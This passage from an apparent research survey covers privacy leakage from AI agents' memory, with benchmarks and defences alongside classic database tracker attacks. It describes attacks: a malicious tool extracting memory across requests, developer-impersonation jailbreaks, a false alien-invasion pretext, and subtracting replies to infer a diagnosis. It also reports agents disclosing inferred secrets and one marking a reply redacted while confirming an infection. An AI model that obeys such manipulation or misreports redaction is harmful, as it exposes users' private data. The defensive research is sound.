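Task completion was low throughout. The model completed 12.8 per cent of tasks without any history, and memory added only a few percentage points, so there was little benefit for a defence to remove. Across the six systems, only 61 of the 546 answers that disclosed sensitive information completed the task.

The privacy instruction told the model to share no more than necessary and warned it about combining records. It made almost no difference with A-Mem. With MemGPT it roughly halved disclosure, while refusals rose from 10.0 to 18.8 per cent.

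Masking replaced names, organisations and places with placeholders and made dates less precise. This ended disclosure because it removed the facts, but their loss also cut A-Mem's task completion to about a quarter of its earlier level. Keeping a single record also worked by removing information, since no one record held the service, place and date together. It reduced task completion less, presumably because one record is sometimes enough for a simple task.

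Removing shared identifiers barely changes the overall completion rate in the table, but it worsens results on tasks that ask for specific content. MemJoin has 204 of these tasks, and 84 that also require the answer to leave out unrelated personal details. On the 204 content tasks with A-Mem, refusals rose from 10.1 to 19.8 per cent, and average helpfulness fell from 1.67 to 1.53 on a scale of 0 to 3. To complete a task, the agent may need the same connections that expose a private relation.

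The output filter was a separate model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which could keep an answer, delete passages or replace the answer with a refusal. It nearly ended disclosure and raised task completion, but completion rose mainly on the 84 tasks that reward omission, from 21.4 to 54.8 per cent on average across the six memory systems. On the content tasks, average completion fell from 13.6 to 12.0 per cent, which could be chance, and refusals rose from 10.4 to 13.3 per cent.

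For each task, the filter received a description of what the recipient was entitled to know and a list of the kinds of information to leave out, though not the secret itself. A deployed agent may lack such guidance. GPT-5.6 Terra was also one of the three judges, although its vote alone could not decide a label.

Another option is to train the answering model. Yang and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for contextual integrity, the account of privacy on which information should flow only as the norms of its context allow. With A-Mem, the ordinary version disclosed the relation in 6.9 per cent of cases, and in 2.1 per cent when given a prompt about contextual integrity. The trained version with the same prompt disclosed it in 1.0 per cent. But the trained version completed only 5.9 per cent of content tasks, compared with 10.8 per cent for the ordinary version without the prompt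 and 11.3 per cent with it.

### Larger models

MemJoin tested answering models with 3 to 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Size had no simple effect within that range, although the larger of two Gemma models generally disclosed less than the smaller one and completed more tasks. Because the models were small and had low completion rates, it is unclear whether more capable models would disclose as much.

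Qiao and colleagues' results make that unlikely. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 synthetic tasks that each required information from two to five software tools. In their example, an agent prepares an expense report from a bank statement, a calendar, a contact list and a search history. It notices a lunch with a competitor's recruiter and a search about non-compete clauses, and the report it sends to the user's manager suggests that the user is looking for another job.

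The models completed 98.0 per cent of the tasks on average and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 per cent. These rates aren't directly comparable with MemJoin's, because every tool output that the task required also contained a fragment of the secret, and clear hints counted as disclosure. But they show that a model can be very good at a task and still reveal, without being asked, what it has inferred along the way.

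Privacy prompts left disclosure above 86 per cent when the models answered without reasoning. With reasoning, the best prompt lowered it to 69.8 per cent. Fine-tuning one model on examples of safe answers reduced disclosure from 78.4 to 64.8 per cent on a separate test set, with completion almost unchanged.

### When the querier does the joining

In MemJoin, users make ordinary requests and the agent reveals the relation by accident. A deliberate querier could work out the relation without the agent stating it. They could ask when the next appointment is, ask for the booking code in a separate conversation, and look up the code themselves. No reply would contain the relation, so a filter that looks for it would let every reply through. Removing shared identifiers wouldn't help much if the querier knows that the whole store belongs to one person. Masking would still work, because the querier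 couldn't obtain the pieces.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested an attacker of this kind in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. They divided information among several agents, so that one might match customer numbers to names while another matched the same numbers to purchases. The attacker questioned the agents in turn and combined their answers. They also gave the attacker a correct plan of what to ask, which makes the test close to a worst case.

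Agents built on Qwen3-32B blocked 31 per cent of sensitive questions when they only reasoned step by step about each question, and 89 per cent when they also used the history of questions to estimate what the attacker already knew and wanted. The second defence also lowered the success rate of honest users, who need to combine answers too, to between 53 and 62 per cent, depending on the model, compared with 64 to 76 per cent under step-by-step reasoning. A third version, which let the agents pool their histories and gave each one a veto, blocked 86 to 90 per cent of sensitive questions and kept honest users' success rate at 66 to 70 per cent.

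## Restricting which questions are answered

The agents in that last experiment judged each question for themselves, but they answered some of the attacker's questions and turned away some honest users. Query restriction replaces that judgement with a fixed rule that applies regardless of who is asking or why. Curators of statistical databases started with rules like this. Attackers could defeat most of these rules with simple arithmetic, and a similar method works on an agent's memory.

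### Limits on group size

The simplest rule, query-set-size control, depends on how many people a question covers. In a database of n people, the curator picks a threshold k and answers a question about a group C only if

k ≤ |C| ≤ n − k,

where |C| is the number of people in the group. In a company of 100 people with k = 5, a user can ask for the total salary of any group of 5 to 95 people.

The lower limit stops a snooper from asking about the one 42-year-old man at ABC. The upper limit is needed because subtracting a total for 99 people from the total for all 100 gives the salary of the person left out. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) illustrates this with an invented college of 12 people. Salaries there total $194,000, or $179,000 without female computer science professors. The college has only one such professor, so she earns $15,000.

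### Trackers

Even with both limits in place, a snooper can work out one person's salary by subtracting one permitted answer from another. Suppose the company's legal department has 12 people, one of them a woman. The snooper asks for the department's total salary, $1,140,000, and then for the total salary of its men, $1,030,000. The two questions cover 12 and 11 people, within the limits of 5 and 95. The difference, $110,000, is the woman's salary.

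Denning and colleagues call the second group a tracker. If "in A and in B" describes exactly one person C, the tracker T is everyone in A who is not in B, and for any total q,

q(C) = q(A) − q(T).

The method also reveals yes-or-no facts. To learn whether the woman has taken long-term sick leave, the snooper asks how many people in the legal department are men or have taken such leave. The answer is 12 if she has and 11 if she hasn't. If a department is too small to ask about, the snooper can add the same unrelated group, such as the warehouse staff, to both salary questions. That group's salaries cancel out in the subtraction.

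A tracker of this kind requires some knowledge of the target, and the snooper has to find a new one for each person. Denning and colleagues also found a general tracker, a single group that unlocks every forbidden answer. Its size must lie between 2k and n − 2k, which is 10 to 90 in the company. The 60 men would do:

- The snooper asks for the total salary of the men ($5.4 million) and of the women ($3.6 million). Together these give the whole payroll, Q = $9.0 million, which the rule was supposed to withhold.
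- The snooper asks for the total salary of "the chief executive or any man". The chief executive is a woman, so this covers 61 people and comes to $5.7 million.
- The snooper asks for the total salary of "the chief executive or any woman", which covers 40 people and comes to $3.6 million.
- The last two answers add up to $9.3 million. They include everyone once and the chief executive twice, so subtracting Q leaves her salary, $0.3 million.

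In symbols, q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − Q. Every question falls within the limits, because adding fewer than k people to a group of between 2k and n − 2k can't produce a group larger than n − k. A similar formula works for forbidden groups that are too large. Once the snooper has Q, they can get any forbidden answer with at most four more questions.

General trackers are also common. Denning and colleagues proved that one exists whenever n is at least 4k and the people fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. In the company, 11 job titles would be enough. Denning and colleagues also cite a result showing that when the values of each attribute are equally common, trackers often make up more than 99 per cent of possible groups, so a snooper can find one by guessing.

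A much higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. General trackers can exist until k exceeds a quarter of n, and a variant with two nested groups works up to a third of n. To rule out both, the company would need k = 34 and could answer questions only about groups of 34 to 66 people. Even then, a snooper could usually find a tracker for a particular person. Denning and colleagues concluded that no database can give exact statistics about arbitrary groups and keep every individual's data completely secret.

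According to *Inference Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, New Zealand's health service encrypted the names in a medical database and refused questions that covered fewer than six records. The service then realised that these measures were not enough and limited access to a few specially cleared statisticians.

Size limits can still serve as one layer of protection. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) describes a related rule based on how finely a question divides the population. In a database of 500 people, two attributes with 2 and 3 possible values make 6 groups of about 83 people each, while attributes with 10 and 50 values make 500 groups with an average of one person. The curator refuses the second breakdown. In 27 real databases, requiring an average of 17 people per group left an identification risk of about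 1 per cent. Denning and Schlorer recommend combining such a rule with a simple size limit and some noise in the answers.

### Limits on overlap

The subtraction in the legal department works because the two questions have 11 people in common. Under query-overlap control, the curator keeps a list of the groups already covered and refuses any question that shares more than r people with one of them. With r = 1, the snooper who has the department's total can't get the total for its men.

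Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out how much protection this gives. In their model, every question asks for the sum over exactly k people, no two questions share more than r people, and the snooper already knows l of the values. To find another value exactly, the snooper needs at least

1 + (k − l − 1)/r

questions. The reason is that everyone whose salary the snooper doesn't know, apart from the target, must appear in at least two questions, or their salary won't cancel out. The first question introduces k people, and each later question can repeat at most r of them.

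With k = 5, r = 1 and no prior knowledge, the minimum is five questions, so a curator who stops after four reveals nobody's exact salary. Dobkin and colleagues also give a method that finds an exact salary in nine questions if the database has at least 21 people. Prior knowledge weakens the protection, and the guaranteed minimum falls to two questions for a snooper who knows three salaries. The result covers only exact values, and the total for five people may be enough for a good estimate.

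This protection severely limits what can be released. An ordinary salary report gives the total for all staff, then for men and women, then for each department. Under overlap control, releasing the first figure rules out all the others, since every group overlaps with the whole company. If r is zero and k is 5, the company can release at most 20 answers, because 100 people make only 20 separate groups of five. Denning and Schlorer concluded that the method was of no practical interest.

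The curator must also decide whose questions to compare. If all users share one list of past questions, the first researcher's questions block answers that the next researcher needs. Keeping a separate list for each user lets two users pool their answers, or one person open two accounts. *Inference Control* calls both this problem and the growing work of checking each question against earlier ones "usually insurmountable". Overlap control is the crudest rule that depends on earlier questions, and query auditing is meant to make better use of the same history.

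### Subtracting one reply from another

A querier can use the same method on an agent without asking for any numbers. Suppose a scheduling application asks a user's agent which afternoons the user has free next week. The agent replies that Monday, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday are free. The application then asks which afternoons would be free if the user could move any medical appointments, and the agent lists all five. Both requests are about scheduling, and neither reply mentions an appointment, but the application can compare the replies and infer that the user has a medical appointment on Tuesday afternoon.

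When a family shares an agent, the querier can leave out a person instead of a topic. A guest asks for a dinner menu for the four of them, then for one in case Sam can't come. If bread and pasta appear only on the second menu, Sam may well avoid gluten. Menus vary between replies, so one comparison gives weaker evidence than subtracting two salaries does, but the guest can repeat both requests to gather more evidence.

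Neither of the database rules would help much here. A minimum group size is useless when the memory is about one person. It could make sense for a team's shared memory, but many queriers can also write to that memory. Someone could add four invented colleagues with known salaries, then ask about a "group" of five to work out the salary of the one real member. *Inference Control* describes a similar weakness in a medical research database planned in Iceland in the late 1990s, which replaced patients' names with encrypted numbers. Anyone able to enter records could have added an aspirin prescription for the prime minister, seen which number it appeared under, and looked up the other records with that number.

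Overlap control would be even less practical for an agent's memory than for a database, because most personal requests draw on the same few records, such as where the user lives, what they eat and when they work. If the agent could use each of these only once, it would have to refuse most requests after the first few.

### Rules that software can enforce

Other fixed rules suit agents better because they depend on the topic of a record, the number of requests or the identity of the recipient. Ordinary software can apply these rules before the model receives anything. The alternative is to give the model the records and the rules and rely on it to comply.

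*GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents that share one memory among many people, tested how well models follow an access policy. It has 91 long simulated histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, with 2,218 test questions. The agent received the policy and the identity of the person asking, and committed a violation if it revealed protected information or failed to refuse or redact. GPT-5.4, given the full history, committed violations on 10.4 per cent of the access tests in the medical setting and 33.9 per cent in the office setting.

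Retrieving only part of the history, taking into account the requester's identity and the access policy, had mixed effects. In the medical setting, violations fell from 25.0 per cent with ordinary retrieval to 10.9 per cent, but correct answers to authorised questions also fell, from 64.8 to 37.1 per cent. In the office setting, violations fell from 29.8 to 19.9 per cent and correct answers rose slightly. Many of the failures in the medical setting with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, came from indirect questions. In one test, a relative asked whether a patient's chart concerned dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection. One agent labelled its reply as redacted but still confirmed the infection. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but withholding the record from the model would prevent them.

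**Topic bans.** A ban can apply to questions or to records. A ban on health questions would not affect the meal-planning application, which asks only about food. A ban on health records would keep the diagnosis out of the model's context if the software labels them correctly. But a note that the user takes metformin, a diabetes drug, with breakfast could easily be labeled "food".

**Rate limits.** Dobkin and colleagues showed that capping the number of questions can give a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on a strict limit on what each answer contains, which an agent's free-text replies lack. In the invented example, the meal-planning application needed only four replies to infer the diagnosis, and a planner that could ask only three questions would be of little use. A cap must also cover the whole period in which an attacker can act. Agent frameworks commonly allow 5 to 20 tool calls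 per user request, but the malicious tool that Gao and colleagues tested got around this limit by resuming its extraction during later requests.

### Access by audience

A third kind of rule decides which records the agent may use according to who will see the reply. Many products do this by giving each user a separate store. That is too coarse for a personal agent that talks to its owner's contacts, because the same contact may take part in both private and group conversations. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a finer rule. Each record m carries its audience, Aud(m), which is the set of people present when the agent recorded it. Before each reply, the software identifies the current viewers, V, and puts a record in the model's context only if

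V ⊆ Aud(m).

Every current viewer must therefore have belonged to the record's original audience. The table applies this to an owner with two contacts, Alice and Bob.

| Who was present when the agent made the record | Owner alone | Owner and Alice | Owner and Bob | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner alone | Use | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Owner and Alice | Use | Use | Withhold | Withhold |
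| All three | Use | Use | Use | Use |

The agent can remind Bob in private of something from the group chat, but it can't bring up Alice's private conversation in the group. If the software can't determine who is present, it uses only public records, since anyone might be there. Text that an attacker plants in memory can reach only the audience of the conversation it came from, even if the text specifies a different audience.

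Liu tested an implementation on 79 synthetic scenarios. It put no forbidden facts in the context, kept the permitted facts in all 79, and fell back to public records in all 16 cases where the viewer was unclear. A version without the rule included the forbidden facts in every scenario because Liu defined it to do so. As Liu acknowledges, the absence of forbidden facts follows from the rule itself, so the tests mainly check that the software applies the rule correctly. They are less informative about one of the system's three stores, a network of linked facts, because Liu inspected how the software reads from it but hadn't yet filled it with test records.

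The rule sometimes withholds information that everyone present already has. If Alice and Bob each told the agent privately about the same party, it can't mention the party when both are present, because neither record has both of them in its audience. Liu accepts this because working out what people know in common would require the software to interpret the records and could introduce new leaks. Similarly, while a newcomer to a group is present, the agent can't use anything it recorded in the group before they joined, unless it was public.

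### What exclusion guarantees

Excluding a record can keep replies from revealing anything about its contents, no matter how many questions an attacker asks. Suppose two stores differ only in the contents of one excluded record. If the software builds the same prompt p from both, the model draws its reply from the same distribution, f_θ(· | p). Even the statistical patterns that exposed secrets in lists of random numbers then reveal nothing about that record.

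The guarantee holds only if the record has no other route into the prompt. Summaries are one such route, since they can combine facts from conversations with different audiences. Liu's system can't trace each fact in its summaries of people and things back to a source, so it shows these summaries only to the owner.

The order of searching and filtering also matters. If the software retrieves the five most relevant records and then removes the forbidden ones, a forbidden record could take the place of a permitted one and change the reply. Liu's system avoids this in its long-term store by searching only permitted records. When someone looks up a particular person or thing, it also gives the same "not found" response whether the entry is missing or forbidden, so the response doesn't reveal that a forbidden entry exists.

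### Permitted records and permitted users

Excluding a record protects it, but the agent may be able to infer the same fact from other records it can use. If the user has let the meal-planning application see that they avoid sugary drinks, count carbohydrates and eat at fixed times, the application can guess the diagnosis without the health record. Dobkin and colleagues pointed out in 1979 that access controls don't take into account what the data mean or keep a history of what users have already learned. Liu's rule has the same limit, since it checks each record separately.

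Access rules also don't stop an attacker whose text reaches the agent while it is serving the authorised user. When the owner is alone with the agent, every record passes Liu's test. If the agent then reads a web page or tool response containing hidden instructions, those instructions enter a context that may hold the owner's most private records. Liu doesn't claim to prevent this. Gao and colleagues' malicious tool exploited the same gap. With GPT-5-mini, users still got a proper answer to their own request 61.5 per cent of the time, so many of them would have noticed nothing wrong.

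A developer could close part of this gap by counting each connected tool as a viewer, since Liu's rule treats people and software alike. The agent would then withhold any record whose audience didn't include the tool. But an assistant connected to a web search service could no longer use anything its owner had told it in private, even to answer a question that needed no search.

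## Restricting what is stored and what reaches the model

Developers can limit the damage when access rules fail by giving the agent less to expose. Memory software can store short facts instead of whole conversations, retrieve fewer of them, replace names and numbers with placeholders, or send the model only the data a task needs.

All of these rely on a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let X be the original conversations and Z what the software keeps. For the answer A to any future question,

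I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) uses this to explain why compression hurts memory: it can't add information about the answer, and the software has to choose what to drop before it knows the question. The inequality also holds with a secret S in place of A. However cleverly an attacker words a query, the replies can't reveal more about S than Z does, provided the agent has no other source. The benefit of compression therefore depends on which details it drops.

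### Planted strings and three levels of summary

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how much compression hinders the user and the attacker. They took 500 chat histories from LongMemEval, a benchmark whose questions depend on earlier sessions, and planted three secrets in each. A typical secret was the user's private session token, XQ7-VIOLET-3829. About 5.6 billion strings have this form, so an agent that reproduced a planted one must have got it from memory.

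The memory held either the user's messages as written, a list of key personal facts, or one sentence per session. For each question, the software retrieved one, three or six items. The researchers probed the agent in three ways: they asked for the planted token (direct), asked what the agent remembered about the user (indirect), or posed as a developer who wanted a debugging dump (jailbreak). Recall was the share of ordinary questions about the user that the agent answered correctly, and extraction was the share of planted tokens it reproduced exactly.

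When messages were stored as written, raising the retrieval depth from one item to six increased recall on Google's Gemma 3 12B from 0.46 to 0.66. Extraction rose from 0.47 to about 0.90, so the attacker gained roughly twice as much as the user. Storing summaries instead changed the balance, as these averages over the three depths show.

| What the memory stored | Gemma 3 12B: recall | Gemma 3 12B: extraction | GPT-4o-mini: recall | GPT-4o-mini: extraction |
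|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages as written | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Key facts | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| One sentence per session | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

Using key facts reduced extraction by about 60 per cent on both models and lowered recall by five points. The drop in recall depends on the questions, and it was 11 to 12 points on a subset of 100 histories with more questions about preferences.

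The probes also show that refusing suspicious requests gives little protection. GPT-4o-mini refused the debugging dump every time. On the same 100 histories, with messages stored as written, it revealed the string in 66 per cent of cases when the attacker simply asked for it.

### Details that a summary keeps

A model that selects key personal facts will probably drop a random token but keep the fact that the user has diabetes. Results from Chen, Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. They distinguished facts that must be recalled as exact strings from facts that can be paraphrased. When one-sentence summaries replaced the messages, Gemma's recall of exact strings fell from 0.40 to 0.32, while its recall of paraphrasable facts barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.43. The user wanted the agent to know these facts, but a diagnosis can also be paraphrased, and an attacker can ask for it as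 easily as the user can. The study's measure of extraction would also miss a paraphrased secret, a limitation noted in its conclusion.

Exact strings also survive when they belong to a fact worth keeping. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted statements such as a new door code, 28352, in long conversations and had language models write the memories. Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model they tested, copied the exact secret into a summary or fact for 60 of 71 planted statements. The models, instructions and conversations all differed from those in the LongMemEval tests, so the wording of the secret may not explain the whole difference in results. Even so, the 60 per cent reduction is a poor guide to how well summaries protect door codes, and an even poorer one for diagnoses.

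Shorter records can still help somewhat with sensitive facts. *InferPriv* (2026) compared bare statements of a sensitive attribute with records that kept some context from the source document. When the model was told to respect privacy, its replies supported an inference about the attribute in 14.0 per cent of cases with bare statements and 21.0 per cent with the fuller records. Deleting the attribute's name from the fuller records lowered their rate only to 20.6 per cent. Similarly, removing the word "diabetes" from a note about insulin and blood sugar tests would presumably do little to hide the condition.

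### Copies that outlive the original

Summaries also make deletion harder, because they are copies. With key-fact summaries on Gemma, Chen, Zhang and colleagues could extract 21 per cent of the secret strings before any deletion, and still 21 per cent after deleting them from the original messages alone. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure after the same deletion was 22 per cent. The rate fell to zero when they rewrote the summary from the cleaned messages, removed the strings from both the messages and the summary, or put a redaction mark in both. The deletion tests used only 50 histories, so a low residual rate could have gone unnoticed.

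*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared, for each secret, an agent that had received and then deleted it with a matched control agent that had never received it. One direct question recovered the deleted secret from Qwen2.5-7B in about two thirds of cases, and never from the control. The summary in this test joined the original records word for word, so by design a full copy remained after deletion.

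Their second experiment removed that copy but left the three parts of the code in separate records, with a public rule for combining them. A search of the memory for the deleted code would have found nothing, but three models rebuilt it in 62 to 99 per cent of cases.

To delete the copies, the software must know which memories came from which messages. When the model writes a memory, Ameur and colleagues' system cautiously counts everything in the prompt as a source. If the user deletes a message, the software deletes every memory with that message among its direct or indirect sources. No surviving memory can depend on the deleted message, though a fact from it may survive if another message repeated it. The system enforces this by encrypting each memory with a key that depends on the keys to its sources. Destroying a source's key makes every memory derived from that source unreadable, even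 in backups.

The rule also deletes many innocent memories. If a memory has f source messages and the user deletes a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with probability about

(1 − p)^f.

If each source has a 1 per cent chance of being deleted, a memory with 100 sources survives 37 per cent of the time, and one with four sources survives 96 per cent of the time. In the tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries as it wrote. Deleting 1 per cent of the messages then erased 73.0 per cent of the derived memories, compared with 3.8 per cent when the model wrote from windows of four messages. Rewriting the lost summaries from the surviving messages restored answer quality and took one model call per affected session.

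Small windows make deletion more precise, but more secrets remain in memory until someone requests their deletion. With four-message windows, the model copied 68 of the 71 secrets into derived memories, compared with 60 for whole sessions.

Current products fall well short of this standard. Ameur and colleagues found that when version 2.2.1 of mem0 deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that most designs for forgetting only lower a record's weight over time, so the right query can still retrieve it. Users also can't ask to delete records they don't know about. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, and found that questions about specific attributes revealed on average 21.2 per cent more stored information than the memory pages displayed.

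### Retrieving fewer records

In the LongMemEval tests, retrieval depth no longer seemed to matter once memories were summarised. If no summary contains the token, retrieving more summaries can't reveal it. But those histories had at most six sessions each. On 50 longer conversations, with 19 to 32 sessions each, extraction from key-fact memories on Gemma still rose with depth, from 0.20 to 0.34, before levelling off. A real user's memory may span hundreds of sessions, so a developer who relies on summaries should still limit depth.

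The software can retrieve only records that are similar enough to the question, instead of a fixed number of records. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this on PersistBench, where memories from one part of a user's life can intrude on questions about another. A similarity threshold cut the intrusion rate from 56.2 to 24.4 per cent, but raised the rate at which the model failed to use a helpful memory from 23.3 to 71.3 per cent. A memory can be relevant to a question without resembling it. For example, a note about metformin is relevant to a request for breakfast ideas.

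Sorting the memories without removing any worked better. Software grouped them under headings such as health, finance and family, and added new headings where needed. Intrusion fell by 8.8 percentage points on average across seven models, and failures to use helpful memories fell slightly, to 20.7 per cent. Sorting makes accidents rarer, but every record is still in the prompt, so an attacker can still ask for it.

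### Placeholders that the user's device fills in

Masking stopped disclosure in the MemJoin tests but ruined many answers, because the masked values never came back. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemPrivacy*, keep the values on the user's device and restore them there:

- A small model on the device finds private passages in the user's message and replaces each with a typed label, so that an email address becomes EMAIL_1. The device stores the list that links labels to values.
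- The cloud service writes memories, retrieves them and composes a reply using only the labels.
- The device puts the real values back before it shows the reply to the user.

The user can choose how much to hide. The system always leaves general tastes and habits readable. It divides other information into three more sensitive categories: information that identifies or locates a person; information that could do serious harm if exposed, such as medical records; and credentials, such as passwords.

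Hiding all three upper levels lowered accuracy on two benchmarks by only 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points across three memory systems, Mem0, LangMem and Memobase. Irreversible masking lowered it by 8 to 42 points. Labels without a type, such as Mask_1, lowered it by 3 to 9 points, so labelling a hidden value as an email address or a medicine helps the cloud model store and find it.

The protection depends on the model that finds private passages. The best version scored 87 out of 100 for recall on a benchmark dense with private details and 95 on one closer to ordinary chat. These scores include partial credit for a wrong type or level, so they don't translate directly into a share of missed passages. Even if the model missed only 5 per cent of mentions, each independently, a phone number mentioned ten times would have a 40 per cent chance of reaching the cloud at least once.

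*MemPrivacy* defines leakage as the chance that any attack recovers a private value from what the cloud receives, but its experiments measure detection accuracy and include no such attack. Even perfect detection would protect the values only from the cloud provider and anyone who gets into its systems. A querier who sees the restored reply still sees the real values. The method also suits values the agent only has to copy better than values it has to reason about. An agent can fill in a form with ADDRESS_1 without knowing the address, but it can't plan meals around CONDITION_1 unless it knows whether that means diabetes or a nut allergy.

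### Passing on only what a task needs

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier design, addresses attackers who talk directly to a personal agent as it deals with outside parties, for example to book a restaurant table. The attacker invents circumstances that seem to justify disclosure. In one message, the attacker claimed that aliens would attack the Earth unless the agent revealed the user's age. When asked plainly, an agent built on Gemini Ultra withheld 94 per cent of the data it should have withheld, but this fell to 45 per cent after a single message of this kind.

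Their defence uses two models. The first, the minimiser, receives the user's data U and the task t that the user has set, and selects the data the task needs. The second talks to the outside party and has only that selection. When the outside party sends a question q, the reply is

A(q, t, M(t, U)),

where M is the minimiser and A the model that replies. Since q doesn't appear inside M, no message from the outside party can change the selection. An attacker who completely controls the second model gets M(t, U) and nothing more. With this design, the Gemini Ultra agent withheld 97 per cent of what it should have under the same attack. It also shared less of what the task did need, 87 per cent compared with 98.

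How well this limits what an attacker can get depends on the minimiser's selection, and the minimiser is a language model with no formal guarantee. Across all tasks, it passed on the user's age in half of the cases where the task didn't call for it. It also needs a precise description of the task. When it was given only the general area, such as scheduling or recommendations, the agent's protection rate without any attack fell from 97 to 69 per cent. The tests used 20 invented users, each with 26 neatly labelled fields such as "medications". A real memory consists of free-text notes that mix several subjects, which are harder to sort.

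Sometimes an honest outside party needs more data than the minimiser selected, as when a doctor asks about a patient's lifestyle. The agent can then ask the user for permission to share it. This leaves the decision to the user rather than to a model that can be misled by a false story about an alien invasion, although a persuasive story may also mislead the user.

Later systems try to learn what each user is willing to share. In *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe PANOLA, an assistant that learns these preferences and negotiates what to release. They caution that tests of the released data don't show what the learning process reveals. Such an assistant also has to store the preferences it learns, and a rule such as "never mention my Tuesday appointments to work contacts" is itself sensitive.

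### Inference from the data that remains

Suppose a minimiser passes the model only one record for the meal-planning application's requests, that the user prefers food without added sugar. As before, one user in ten has diabetes. Suppose 80 per cent of users with diabetes have this record, and 20 per cent of other users do. The record then multiplies the odds of diabetes by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31 per cent. If replies depend on the diagnosis only through this record, the application can't raise that probability any further, however many meals it requests. When the replies drew on the diagnosis itself, four replies were enough to raise it to 90 per cent.

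Removing the diagnosis therefore sets a ceiling on what the application can infer, but the figure of 31 per cent results from how strongly sugar avoidance and diabetes are correlated among users, not from anyone's choice. If the task also needs to know that the user counts carbohydrates and eats at fixed times, and each of these facts independently multiplies the odds by four, the ceiling rises to 88 per cent. The minimiser has worked correctly in both cases. To calculate the ceiling, a developer would need to know how every combination of records relates to every protected fact. Yang and colleagues showed that testing which values are visible doesn't reveal this.

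Personal facts can become inferable even when users try to keep them out of the store. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), participants talked to a support agent over 30 sessions and were told not to state eight personal attributes. By the end, between three and six of the eight could be inferred correctly, and most became inferable during sessions in which the agent had access to its memory. In those sessions, the agent mentioned or presupposed the attributes about four times as often as in sessions without memory, and participants usually didn't correct it.

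## Auditing the query history, and what a refusal reveals

Passing fewer records to the model limits what any reply can reveal, but it doesn't account for what earlier replies have revealed. Query auditing does this by using software, called an auditor, to check the query history. The auditor can allow a question until earlier answers make it dangerous, so it should refuse less often than a fixed rule. But the querier also sees the refusals and can learn from them.

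### Offline and online auditing

Offline auditing examines a finished list of questions and answers to find out whether a disclosure has happened. In online auditing, the auditor decides whether to answer or refuse each question as it arrives.

According to *Auditing SQL Queries* (Motwani, Nabar and Thomas, 2008), an offline audit of a database needs the past queries, a specification of which data should have stayed confidential, and a definition of what makes a set of queries suspicious. Definitions that detect disclosures more reliably can be harder to check.

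An agent could run an offline audit and warn the user that the meal-planning application has probably worked out their diagnosis. The warning comes too late to prevent the disclosure, but the audit can safely read the whole store as long as only the user sees the result. If the agent then cuts the application off, the application can detect the cutoff, which is in effect a refusal.

### Auditing sums with linear algebra

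Sums of salaries are the easiest case. Suppose a database holds the salaries of Ana, Ben and Cara, in thousands of dollars. Each question asks for the total of some group, so the auditor can write it as a row of ones and zeros that shows who is in the group:

- Ana + Ben = 110, written (1, 1, 0)
- Ben + Cara = 130, written (0, 1, 1)

The querier can multiply these rows by any weights and add them up. Ana's salary is revealed exactly when some combination equals (1, 0, 0), and the other two salaries are revealed when one equals (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), respectively. Weights a and b give (a, a + b, b), which can't equal any of these, so the two answers are safe together. Salaries of 50, 60 and 70 fit both answers, but so do 50 + t, 60 − t and 70 + t for any t.

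If the querier now asks for the total of Ana and Cara, the auditor adds the row (1, 0, 1) and finds that

(1, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 1) + (1, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 0).

The answer would be 120, and the querier could compute Ana's salary as (110 − 130 + 120)/2 = 50, so the auditor refuses. It would also refuse the total for all three people, because subtracting the first answer would reveal Cara's salary.

Chin and Ozsoyoglu proposed Audit Expert, an early auditor of sum queries, in 1982. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* explains that people considered it suitable only for small databases when it had to decide on queries as they arrived. Used statically, it needs much less time and storage and can handle large databases.

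The linear audit uses only the rows, which the querier already knows, and not the salaries, so the querier could predict every refusal and learns nothing from it. But the method protects only exact values, and it assumes that a salary could be any number. If the querier knows that salaries can't be negative, the first answer shows that Ana earns at most 110.

### Yes-or-no values

That assumption fails for facts such as whether someone has a medical condition. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, gives an example with four unknowns, each of which is 1 for yes or 0 for no:

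- w + x + y = 1
- y + z = 1
- x + z = 1

If the values could be any numbers, many solutions would fit, such as w = 0 and 0.5 for each of the others, so the linear audit would allow all three answers. With only ones and zeros, there is a single solution. The last two equations make x and y equal, and they can't both be 1 because the first total would then be at least 2. So x and y are 0, and w and z are 1.

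Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved in 2003 that auditing such sums is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and finding one would also give fast methods for a large class of other hard problems. The auditor can show that a person's value is still hidden by finding two solutions that give different values for it, but to show that the value is revealed, it must rule out every solution in which the value is different. Checking every possibility takes about a billion steps for 30 people and 10³⁰ for 100, although there are often shortcuts.

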